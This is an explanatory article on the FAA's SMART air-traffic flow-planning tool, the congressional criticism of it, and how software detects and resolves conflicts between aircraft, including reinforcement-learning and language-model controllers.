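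FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, a member asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned a safety officer working on the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark. His strongest example was hypothetical. When a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert, and SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route them around it.

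### The critics and the replies

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. In his office's statement, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), Beyer says that controllers had no part in its design and no training before it arrived. He demands feedback from controllers and independently verified stress tests before the FAA resumes using it. He also recalls the January 2025 collision near the airport, which killed 67 people. That comparison overstates the danger, because SMART does not do the work of keeping a helicopter and an airliner apart on final approach, but his complaint about training doesn't depend on it.

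According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, but he still co-led a letter asking for a pause. In the letter, which Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) published, the signatories asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how it records recommendations that people override. They also asked whether SMART counts as "high-impact" AI under a White House budget office memorandum. That label would require testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The answer may depend on whether a planning tool is part of a traffic control system, a question that also confused the public debate.

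Other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is more a risk with chatbots than with forecasting tools, although a forecasting tool can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

The controllers' union, NATCA, has not judged SMART's effects because, it says, it was not involved. Its president, Nick Daniels, had sounded open to the idea in April. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, and added that the country had lacked a system for managing its airspace "before the day even begins". The union therefore objects more to how the FAA introduced SMART than to flow planning by software.

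Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, thinks SMART is a step in the right direction but will do little about the staffing shortage and the compulsory overtime it causes. He is probably right. SMART takes controller staffing as an input, so it can plan around an understaffed sector, but it can't open a second position there. It might reduce some of the resulting delays by moving flights to wherever there is spare capacity. The FAA also claims that SMART will reduce controllers' workload, but that needs evidence from control rooms, and so far the agency has published only reroutes and fuel savings.

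The FAA and the transportation department reply that phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the national expansion, and that specialists review every recommendation around the clock, Davis reports. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the software, and invited critics to "come and see it". A demonstration would help with the fear that a machine is directing aircraft, but it would not replace the test results that the lawmakers asked for. Two dozen House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received nothing of substance. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the agency declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers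 directly.

### An FAA experiment with an unreliable aid

The main reassurance from both the FAA and the company is that a person decides. How well this protects against poor recommendations depends on whether that person can spot them. An experiment at the FAA's technical centre tested something close to this. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), 16 volunteers who had never worked in flow management rerouted flights around a storm.

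In each scenario the volunteers had four minutes to find new routes for five flights. Each flight had six possible routes, and the experimenters scored every route on its weather, the congestion in the volunteer's own centre and the next one, and the delay. For instance, the penalty was 14 points for each extra aircraft in the volunteer's own centre and 7.4 for each minute of delay. Looking up the details of a route took three seconds, so checking everything was slow. In most scenarios an aid suggested either one route or three, with their details already on the screen.

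The experimenters varied how reliable the aid was. When it made one suggestion, the reliable version picked the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. The unreliable version picked the second or third best. They also varied the workload by adding side tasks, such as reporting crowded sectors and forwarding messages.

Volunteers scored higher when the aid was reliable and when their workload was low. They scored lowest when the aid was unreliable and the workload was high. At low workload, the unreliable aid lowered scores much less, because people had time to look at other routes. They also noticed the difference in quality, rating their reliance on the aid at 6.48 on a 10-point scale when it was reliable and 4.11 when it was not.

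Woroch and colleagues also report that people relied on the aid more when they were busy, but the averages they give, 5.14 and 5.16, are nearly identical. The scores are better evidence that workload matters. Two other findings bear on how a provider might introduce such a tool. A reliable aid worked better when it offered one suggestion rather than three. The half of the volunteers who had learned in advance when the aid tended to be wrong outscored the others under high workload, but the two groups did equally well under low workload.

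The study was small and used novices, and even its unreliable aid suggested decent routes. Professional traffic managers might catch more errors, or they might trust their own habits and ignore good advice, so Woroch and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with professionals. Still, flow managers need help most on stormy, busy days, the conditions in which the volunteers had the least time to check the aid's suggestions. Training people on where the tool is weak costs little, and the lawmakers' questions about training seem reasonable in light of the experiment.

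### What a wrong forecast costs

If a flow tool undercounts the nine o'clock traffic by eight flights, several people can still respond before any two aircraft come close to each other. The supervisor sees the numbers rise and may split the sector. The planner can ask neighbouring sectors to hold traffic back. The executive controller still separates every pair of aircraft, with the short-term conflict alert and cockpit collision-avoidance equipment as backups. A forecasting error usually leaves much more time to respond than an error in an instruction to turn or climb, which may leave a minute or two. The forecasting error results in delays, diversions, extra fuel use or an hour of heavy workload for the radar controller.

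The safety risk is in the difficult hours, when overloaded controllers make mistakes. A forecast that regularly underestimates traffic would reduce the safety margin that the other layers rely on. A national tool could also repeat the same error in many places at once. If it misjudged a storm, it might recommend the same detour to dozens of flights and fill a sector that nobody had planned to staff.

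An outage would do similar harm. On 13 November, three days after SMART went national, a failure in the FAA's telecommunications network stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's attempt to configure a router on a faulty fibre-optic line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). If SMART fails today, the command centre can go back to its older flow system. Once FMDS replaces that system, the centre will need another fallback, and lawmakers have asked the FAA what it would be.

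## How software predicts conflicts between aircraft

Flow planning limits how many aircraft enter a sector, but some will still be on course to pass too close to each other. To find these pairs, software estimates each aircraft's position and speed, predicts both paths, calculates how close they will come, compares that distance with the separation minimum and decides whether to alert the controller. The closest-approach calculation is exact, so errors come from the data and predictions that go into it. Controllers complain mostly about the last step, because many of the alerts are useless to them.

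### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Radar gives only an approximate position. In an FAA study, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) imitated radar's errors by adding noise of 0.23 degrees to the direction of each simulated return. At 100 nautical miles from the antenna, that shifts an aircraft's apparent position about 0.4 nautical miles to one side. If software calculated speed from only two returns six seconds apart, one such error could change the result by 240 knots. The software therefore smooths over many returns, which makes its estimate lag briefly when an aircraft starts to turn.

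The simplest prediction is that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at their present speed. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After a time t, the relative position is r + vt. The distance between the aircraft is smallest at

t = −(r·v) / |v|²

and the miss distance is |r + vt| at that moment. To calculate r·v, multiply the eastward parts of r and v, multiply the northward parts, and add the two results. The formula comes from writing the squared distance as |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|² and finding the time at which it stops falling. If t is negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

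Suppose A is at (0, 0) and flies east at 480 knots. B is at the same altitude, 40 miles to the east and 36 miles to the south, and flies north at 480 knots. Then r is (40, −36) and v is (−480, 480), so r·v is −36,480 and |v|² is 460,800. The closest approach comes after 0.079 hours, or 4.75 minutes. By then each aircraft has flown 38 miles, which puts A at (38, 0) and B at (40, 2). They are 2.8 miles apart, less than the 5-mile minimum, so this is a conflict. They would lose separation about 22 seconds before the closest point, so the controller has a little under four and a half minutes to prevent it.

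If either aircraft is climbing or descending, the software must also check whether the two will be less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at any time during the 44 seconds they are within 5 miles of each other.

### Why the predicted paths are uncertain

If B's ground speed is really 525 knots, the closest approach comes after 4.5 minutes and the aircraft pass 5.2 miles apart, which is not a conflict. A 9% error in one aircraft's speed is enough to change whether the software predicts a conflict.

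Software would rarely be this wrong about an aircraft in steady cruise, because radar shows how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground. But suppose B is still on another heading and will turn north in a minute. The software then has to estimate B's ground speed after the turn by adding the forecast wind to its speed through the air, and a tailwind 45 knots stronger than forecast would produce this error. Smaller speed errors matter more when the software predicts further ahead. An error of 10 knots shifts an aircraft's predicted position by 0.8 miles after 4.75 minutes and by 3.3 miles after 20 minutes, which is how far ahead a conflict probe looks.

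Weight matters when an aircraft climbs. The Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard model of aircraft performance, calculates the rate of climb roughly as

(thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

multiplied by a factor for the power that goes into gaining speed instead of height. An aircraft 10% heavier than the software assumes will climb at least 9% more slowly. If it climbs at 1,800 feet a minute instead of 2,000, it is 1,000 feet lower than predicted after five minutes, which is the whole vertical minimum. Pilots add a further delay. At 480 knots, a crew that takes 30 seconds to begin a turn flies four miles on the old heading.

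The short-term alert avoids some of these errors. But straight-line methods like it miss conflicts that an aircraft's planned turn is about to create, unless the software also checks for conflicts using its velocity after the turn, as *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) suggests. Tools that look further ahead need the planned route. The method in *Solution space path planning* (2026) cuts each aircraft's route into straight segments, pairs segments from the two routes, trims each pair so that both segments start at the same moment, and applies the closest-approach formula to the pair.

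Another approach is to simulate several possible futures. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, an experimental rule-based program for airspace with fixed GPS routes. Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and late pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which nobody gives further instructions, and accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every case. This comes close to the NATS training college's idea of ensuring separation. Parallel lanes seven miles apart allow for most sideways errors, so the main remaining uncertainty is when each aircraft will reach a given point. So far, the developers have tried Mallard only in walkthroughs with controllers and in simplified simulations.

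### What learned prediction adds

The first minutes of a climb give a good indication of how heavy the aircraft is. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) uses this information by fitting a small model to each climb and descent in 21 days of British radar data from September 2019. Each model has six numbers, which convert an aircraft's altitude and airspeed at one radar return into those at the next, six seconds later. These numbers differ between heavy and light aircraft, so the program doesn't need the weight as an input.

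For a new flight, the program takes up to 400 of these models from past flights by the same type of aircraft and runs them side by side. After each radar return, it gives more weight to the models that predicted it well and gradually drops the others. The remaining models then predict the rest of the climb. Pepper and colleagues tested this on six further days of traffic and measured the average error in the predicted time at which aircraft reached the top of the climb or the bottom of the descent.

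| Method | Error in climb (seconds) | Error in descent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BADA, one prediction at the start | 95.6 | 112.2 |
| BADA, restarted from each new altitude | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Present climb or descent rate and speed continued | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Learned models, reweighted after each return | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The learned method was the most accurate, though by less than the headline figures suggest. The paper reports errors 46% lower in climb and 65% lower in descent than with the best competing method. The 65% comes from a comparison with the method in the third row of the table, but the restarted version of BADA was much more accurate in descent, and the learned method's errors were only about a third lower than that version's. All the methods except the first made a new prediction after every radar return, so their averages include easy predictions from just before the aircraft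 levelled off. Errors several minutes ahead are probably larger.

The average error in the distance flown was 3.9 miles in climb and 4.3 miles in descent, which is large compared with the 5-mile minimum separation. The errors are bigger than a few seconds of flight would explain, probably because the models also misjudge speed.

The method depends on having enough recorded flights. It learned from 16,931 climbs by one common Boeing 737 type but only 61 by a large Boeing 787 type, for which assuming that the aircraft would continue its present climb was slightly more accurate. This simpler method also did better for two types of turboprop in descent, since turboprops often descend at a fixed rate. The program can predict a range of likely paths as well as a single one, but Pepper and colleagues have not yet checked whether the real path falls inside the range as often as it should, which would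 be necessary for alerts based on the probability of a conflict. They also measured only errors in the predicted path, so how much the method would improve conflict detection is still unknown.

### When to alert

Predicted paths are uncertain, so alerting only when they come within five miles of each other would miss some real conflicts, and designers add a margin. In the En Route Automation Modernization system (ERAM), which American en-route centres use, the conflict probe draws a box around each predicted position to allow for error. It shows a red alert if the predicted paths come within the minimum, and a yellow one if only the boxes do. With B at 525 knots, the pair in the example might get a yellow alert.

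The probe's settings also determine how early it shows an alert. Under the settings that Willems and colleagues describe as standard, it shows conflicts rated as certain 20 minutes ahead, those with a 50% likelihood 15 minutes ahead, and very unlikely ones only 10 minutes ahead. Engineers have proposed holding the unlikely ones back until about four minutes before the predicted loss of separation, since many will disappear as the aircraft get closer, but this would leave the controller less time to deal with those that remain.

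Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when conflicts are rare. Suppose the software checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are really in conflict. It detects 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. On average, it gives 9.5 correct alerts and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% of the alerts the controller sees are real, even though the software classifies 95% of all pairs correctly.

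Designers can raise the threshold so that the software flags only 1% of the harmless pairs. If this lowers detection to 80%, the software gives about 18 alerts, of which 45% are real, but it misses an average of two conflicts instead of half a conflict. The main benefit learned methods could bring is more accurate prediction, which could remove false alarms without missing more conflicts.

The figures for the real probe are similar. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, analysed tests by FAA engineers on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago centres. Controllers had already resolved most of the real conflicts, so the engineers shifted the timing of flights to create new ones. In the Washington data, 10.5% of the probe's alerts were correct with the existing software and 19.8% with the best improved settings, which cut the number of false alarms for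 each correct alert from about nine to four. In the Chicago data, the share of correct alerts rose from 12.0% to 24.5%.

The reliability of such a probe depends on how it is measured. The best Washington version correctly classified 96% of the pairs in the test, which included any two aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The figure falls to 19% if the probe gets no credit for correctly giving no alert about harmless pairs. Rein and colleagues also combined 12 earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be 65% reliable before it helps people, but the uncertainty ranged from 39% to 72%, and only one of the experiments was about air traffic control. The probe scores above 65% on one measure and below it on the other, so this threshold is of little use for deciding whether to install the probe.

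### What false alarms do to controllers

When most alerts are false, a busy controller has good reason to finish the current task before checking a new alert. An alert for a real conflict looks the same as a false one, so the controller checks it late or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They call responding to an alert *compliance*, and trusting that no alert means no conflict *reliance*. False alarms reduce compliance, and missed conflicts reduce reliance. Missed conflicts are especially dangerous when controllers have stopped looking for conflicts themselves.

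In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off on student pilots. The students kept a cursor on target with a joystick while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby traffic. One version of the alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the other made four false alarms for every miss. With the second version, the students complied less with the alerts but did better on the cursor task and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses.

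This conclusion may not apply to a conflict probe, because more than half of the aircraft in the experiment were in real conflicts. Even in the version with more false alarms, 72% of the simple on-off alerts were correct, compared with 10 to 25% of the alerts from the FAA's probe.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied how working controllers responded to alerts. The FAA had asked for the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The researchers matched 607 short-term conflict alerts from 22 American facilities with radio recordings. Controllers gave no response to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres and 44% of those at airport approach facilities. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they had done so before the alert.

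None of the alerts without a response led to an operational error. Many were so brief that the controller must have solved the problem beforehand or the aircraft must have separated without help. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87% of the alerts were unnecessary. They call these nuisance alerts, because the software worked as designed but gave the controller no useful information. For example, if a controller has already told a pilot to level off at 33,000 feet, software that only projects the current climb forward may still warn about traffic at 34,000.

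The study therefore shows that controllers often don't need to respond to an alert. The researchers say earlier false alarms could cause controllers to miss a real alert, but they did not measure how often this happens. They recommended better ways to suppress known alerts, and alerts that become more noticeable as the danger grows. The FAA bulletin *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of a shorter warning time for approach controllers. The agency had long wanted fewer nuisance alerts but had no hard data for choosing a new setting.

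Ignoring a useful tool is called disuse, and the sound of an alert can contribute to it. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day, in upper airspace in West Africa. According to the study, controllers who hear frequent false conflict alerts may also disregard a system's other alarms if they sound the same.

### Putting the probe in front of the controller

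In American centres, the conflict probe originally appeared only on the planner's screen, so a controller working alone could easily overlook it. FAA researchers wanted to know whether to show it on the main radar display as well, where it would be easier to use but its false alarms would be harder to ignore.

In Zingale, Willems and colleagues' *Separation Management (SepMan 2)* (2012), 18 current and retired controllers handled heavy simulated traffic with the probe's alerts in different places and formats. There were no significant differences in performance, efficiency or safety, but controllers at the radar display looked at a larger share of the alerts when that display showed only the most imminent ones.

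Willems and colleagues followed this with a more detailed experiment. Eight controllers with an average of 26 years' experience each worked alone for 12 runs of 50 minutes, handling a busy high-altitude sector modelled on one in Indianapolis. The researchers planned to compare five levels of reliability, from 60% to 86%, to find the lowest that controllers would accept. But a fault in the simulator kept the main settings the same in every run. Only six of the 12 conditions ran roughly as planned, so the researchers could not answer their main question.

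It still gave useful results about where to show the alerts. Controllers used the probe only when it was on the main display, and rated it more useful there. In 22 cases, a controller cleared an aircraft to a new altitude and then had to take back part of the instruction because of other traffic. The correction took 25.6 seconds on average with an alert on the main display, compared with 62.6 seconds without one. These averages come from only 10 cases with an alert and 12 without, and the times varied widely.

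Some controllers also used the probe to test instructions. In 12 cases, a controller typed in an altitude, saw an alert and changed the instruction before giving it to the pilot. One controller considered moving an aircraft to 34,000 feet to avoid another at 33,000, found that this would cause a new conflict, and turned it ten degrees to the right instead.

Showing the probe on the main display had disadvantages too. Controllers handed aircraft over to the next radio frequency correctly and on time in 79% of cases, compared with 83% when the probe was only on the planner's screen. Observers' ratings also suggested lower situation awareness, because controllers reacted to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves.

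Controllers reported many nuisance alerts only when the older version of the probe was on the main display. That was also the only version designed to show yellow alerts there, so the newer version's improvement may have come from hiding those alerts rather than from better prediction. Willems and colleagues recommend showing only red alerts, but some controllers also wanted to see near-conflicts. One controller, looking at two aircraft that would pass about six miles apart, asked, "How are you two not red?" The probe had given a yellow alert, but on the screen the controller wasn't using. Asked how close aircraft should come before a warning appears, controllers gave answers from 5.5 to 8 miles.

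## How learned systems choose a resolution

Once software has predicted a conflict, it has to find an instruction that resolves the conflict without causing other problems. In the example above, aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, both at 480 knots and at the same altitude, and they will pass 2.8 miles apart in under five minutes. Many instructions would keep them apart. Software can choose among them with hand-written rules, numerical optimisation, imitation of controllers or reinforcement learning, and researchers have recently begun to try language models.

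### What a resolution has to achieve

If B turns 15 degrees to the right, the closest-approach formula gives a miss distance of 9.8 miles. If it turns 15 degrees to the left, the formula gives 4.2 miles, which is still a loss of separation. B was already going to cross four miles ahead of A, so a right turn widens that gap, while a left turn closes it and makes B pass too close behind A.

A resolution also needs margin. A right turn of only 5 degrees leaves 5.2 miles between the aircraft if the crew begins it immediately, but 4.9 miles if they take 30 seconds to begin. With a 15-degree turn, the same delay leaves 9.1 miles. B must also stay clear of all other traffic, even if the radio fails and it continues on the new heading.

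B must then leave the sector at the point and level agreed with the next controller. If it holds the 15-degree turn until the closest approach, it ends up 11 miles east of its route and needs a second instruction to return. The detour adds about three miles. Each instruction takes radio time and adds to the pilot's work, so a good resolution uses few of them. The aircraft must also be able to fly it. A heavy jet near its maximum altitude, for instance, cannot climb out of a conflict.

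### The solution space

An aircraft's *solution space* is the set of headings and speeds that keep it safely apart from other aircraft. At 480 knots, B loses separation from A on any heading between about 17 degrees left and 5 degrees right of its present one. If B changes only its speed, it has to fly slower than 357 knots or faster than 520 to stay separated from A. A jet in cruise can seldom do either, so a speed change alone won't work here.

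To find this space geometrically, one can draw a circle with a five-mile radius around A and two lines from B that just touch it. The lines form a wedge that extends 5.3 degrees to each side of the direct line from B to A, and B's velocity relative to A must point outside it. That velocity now points 3 degrees from the middle of the wedge. The left turn moves it to 4.5 degrees on the other side, which is still inside, and the right turn moves it to 10.5 degrees, well outside.

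Every other nearby aircraft adds its own wedge. If a third aircraft rules out right turns between 3 and 25 degrees, B has to turn right by more than 25 degrees, turn left by more than 17 degrees, or change level. In busy airspace, only a few awkward options may remain, or none.

There are many possible instructions even for one aircraft. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, count 72 headings in steps of 5 degrees and at least 12 relative turns. They estimate that levels, speeds and routes bring the total to well over 100, and probably close to 200.

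### Hand-written rules

A rule-based program returns a standard manoeuvre for a predicted conflict, without any training. Agent Mallard, an experimental program for airspace with fixed GPS routes, sorts conflicts into 36 classes by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, by the angle between their tracks, and by which one is faster. Each class has a ranked list of remedies.

When two aircraft meet head-on at the same level, Mallard first tries moving both to the lane on the same side, such as their own left. These lanes are seven miles apart, and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, so the two stay at least five miles apart. If that fails, Mallard tries sending one aircraft down, and then tries sending one up. A lane also has an advantage over a heading if the radio fails, because an aircraft in a lane continues to a known point, while one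 on a heading may fly out of the sector.

After each remedy, Mallard simulates the whole sector again and deals with the next conflict, if there is one. It goes at most three conflicts deep before it backs up and tries a different remedy. With five remedies for each conflict, it tries at most 125 combinations. If they all fail, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues count this outcome as a failure.

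Rules are typically weak in situations their developers did not foresee. Mallard cannot invent a manoeuvre, and because it handles conflicts in pairs, it may not cope with a dense cluster of aircraft. It also depends on the lanes, so controllers would have to take over when storms force aircraft off them. Simpler rule-based programs that look only a short way ahead can also solve one conflict and create a worse one several minutes later.

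### Numerical optimisation

An optimisation program takes the predicted paths, a list of constraints, and a penalty for everything undesirable, such as extra distance. It then searches for the plan that meets the constraints with the lowest total penalty. It doesn't learn from data. Falcon works in a similar way.

A program that minimised only B's extra distance, in steps of 5 degrees, would turn B 5 degrees to the right, which is the solution that fails after a 30-second delay. An optimiser uses up whatever slack the constraints leave, so its designers have to build the safety margin into the constraints.

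Its other weaknesses are speed and style. If each of ten aircraft has five options, there are almost ten million combinations, and Kent and colleagues note that such methods often struggle to keep up in dense sectors. They also find controllers' preferences hard to express as costs. The resulting paths can satisfy every constraint and still look erratic to a controller, or be hard to put into standard radio phrases. On the other hand, anyone can read the constraints, and some methods guarantee that the plan meets them, provided the aircraft behave as the model assumes.

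### Imitation of controllers

With imitation, developers do not have to write preferences down. They collect recorded conflicts and the controller's response to each, and fit a model that predicts the controller's decision in a new case. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes several such systems. Guleria and colleagues use a sequence of models to predict which aircraft the controller will move, when, and by what angle. The European MAHALO project also builds on such models in its work on advice in the controller's own style.

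Modelling individual controllers takes a lot of data. Guleria's team recorded more than 570 conflicts to model just two controllers, and those models could propose only heading changes. Several other systems also leave out level changes, although some of the surveyed studies found that controllers prefer them. Controllers are also inconsistent, which makes them harder to model. Van Rooijen's team trained neural networks on the decisions of 12 novices and found that individual models predicted decisions better than a general one, but worked best for people who solved similar conflicts in similar ways.

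Training a model on a mix of controllers' habits can be dangerous. Suppose half the controllers in the recordings turn B 15 degrees right and the other half turn it 20 degrees left. Both solutions are safe. A model that predicts one angle and minimises its average squared error will choose the mean, 2.5 degrees left, and the aircraft will pass 1.7 miles apart, closer than if B had not turned at all. Developers can avoid this by having the model choose between kinds of manoeuvre first, or by separating the strategies before training.

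Recordings of controllers' work contain few emergencies and few recoveries from mistakes. If a system trained to imitate controllers makes an unusual error, it may lead to a situation that no controller in the data had to handle.

### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program through practice in a simulator instead of on recordings. At each step, the program receives the *state*, a list of numbers describing the traffic, and chooses an *action*, such as a turn. The simulator moves the aircraft forward and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Over millions of steps, training adjusts the program towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. The trained program is a *policy*, which takes a state and returns an action.

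Carvell and colleagues trained a policy to steer two aircraft at the same level through an artificial sector. The work was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The state consists of ten numbers. Four for each aircraft give the turns needed towards its next two route points, its distance from the route and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The policy has five possible actions. It can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

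The reward at each radar update, every six seconds, is the sum of three penalties:

- route: r₁ = exp(−(x/6)²) − 1
- instructions: r₂ = n/10 − 1 if n is below 10, otherwise 0
- separation: r₃ = (d/150 − 1) × exp(−(m/5)²)
- total: r₁ + 0.3 r₂ + 2 r₃

Here x is an aircraft's distance from its route in miles, n is the number of updates since the last instruction, d is the current distance between the aircraft, and m is how close they will come if nobody intervenes. The policy also receives a bonus at the end for bringing the aircraft to the right exit, keeping them inside the sector and using fewer than 30 instructions for each.

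In the example, d is 53.8 miles and m is 2.8, so the separation penalty is 0.93 at every update. The 15-degree right turn cuts it to 0.03. The instruction adds a penalty of 0.3, which fades over the next minute, so the turn lowers the total penalty immediately. B's route penalty then grows as it drifts off its route, reaching 0.94 at ten miles, so turning B back lowers the total once the danger has passed. Because m is a prediction, the separation penalty applies long before any loss of separation. Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier work that penalised only actual losses, since a policy trained that way can score well with plans that instructors would call unsafe.

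### What the Bluebird policy learned

In tests with navigation alone, a policy trained without the instruction penalty gave an average of 113 instructions in a 30-minute run with two aircraft, often alternating between left and right turns. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5, but the policy still made large turns in several 10-degree steps.

Carvell and colleagues therefore added a procedure they call action-stacking. When the policy chooses a turn, the program immediately runs it again as if the pilot had already received the first instruction, and repeats this until the policy stops turning that aircraft. Seven right turns of 10 degrees, for example, become one instruction to turn right 70 degrees. This halved the average to 7.2 instructions. A policy trained with 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, averaged 6.3, which is not a significant difference.

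The method worked well for navigation, but the conflict tests were harder. After more than 30 million training steps, about 60 hours on a server, the policy with stacking lost separation in one of 100 runs, and the policy with 37 actions did so in nine. This supports the argument that a short list of actions makes learning easier, but both failure rates are far higher than a control centre could accept, especially with only two aircraft. The better policy also gave many instructions, averaging 81 per run, or one every 22 seconds.

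### The diffusion-based method

In the example, a policy should be able to treat both a right turn and a larger left turn as good options. Many reinforcement-learning programs use a probability distribution with a single peak to choose actions, so they tend to settle on one manoeuvre and do badly when something blocks it. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to keep several manoeuvres available.

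One learned policy controls a single aircraft and chooses among 27 actions. Each action combines a turn (5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or none), a speed change (50 knots faster, 50 knots slower or none) and a level change (one up, one down or none). The policy starts with random scores for the actions and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by the state, to produce scores that reflect how good each action is. Two other networks, the critics, estimate the long-term reward of each action, and the policy learns to match the lower of their estimates. Training starts with three other aircraft and gradually increases the number to 36.

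Li and colleagues simulated a square of airspace 400 km wide with three flight levels and 12 crossing routes. The controlled aircraft had to reach a waypoint while seeing only its three nearest neighbours. The researchers compared their method with four established ones. Each flew 1,000 test runs at each traffic density, and these are the results with 48 other aircraft:

| Method | Reached waypoint | Lost separation | Near collision | Ran out of time |
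|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| TD3 | 4.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% | 87.7% |

The diffusion policy was the safest. Replacing only its diffusion part with an ordinary single-peak policy raised losses of separation from 2.8% to 12.3%, so the ability to represent several options seems to matter for safety.

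The 94.1% success rate counts every flight that reached its waypoint without coming within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same level, even if it lost the required 10 km of separation on the way. Twelve of the 1,000 flights (1.2%) ended in a near collision. With 24 other aircraft, there were no near collisions, and 0.2% of flights lost separation.

The flight times are also odd. Successful flights with 48 other aircraft took 302 steps on average, or about two and a half hours at the stated 30 seconds per step. A jet at 800 km/h could cross the square from corner to corner in about 42 minutes. Either the aircraft flew very roundabout or slow routes, or the stated step length is wrong.

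The study also shows that average reward can be a poor measure of safety. The policy trained with PPO, the method the Bluebird researchers used, lost separation almost four times as often as the diffusion policy. Yet the safety part of its reward averaged −2.14, against −1.98 for the diffusion policy. The part for reaching the waypoint made up most of the total, at around −98 for PPO and −96 for the diffusion policy, so the total rewards differed by only about 2%.

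### Language models as controllers

Researchers adapt language models already trained on general text to air traffic. In the most cautious design, a conventional solver finds safe manoeuvres, the controller describes a preference in ordinary words, and the model only filters or ranks the solver's options. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes this approach but takes a more direct one, fine-tuning existing language models on simulated, rule-following examples so that they can keep small drones apart.

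Other researchers have let the model issue the commands. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, put a language model in charge of simulated traffic, partly because it can explain its decisions in words. These explanations can help a controller, but they do not prove that the model reached its decisions that way. Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave several language models different jobs in air traffic management and had them work together in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator.

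Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could handle a controller's radio conversation with a pilot. They transcribed the 36 pairs of messages that a pilot and controllers exchanged during a small aircraft's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Nine models played the controller while the pilot's messages stayed fixed. The researchers tried five sets of instructions of increasing strictness, with and without a transcript of another flight as an example. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the replies from 1 to 5.

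The models averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs and for brevity, but 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. Even GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored only 2.86 for correctness. The true scores may be lower, because the grader saw only the replies most similar to the real controller's. However, a human expert who could see the grader's scores rated 180 of the replies about a point higher for correctness.

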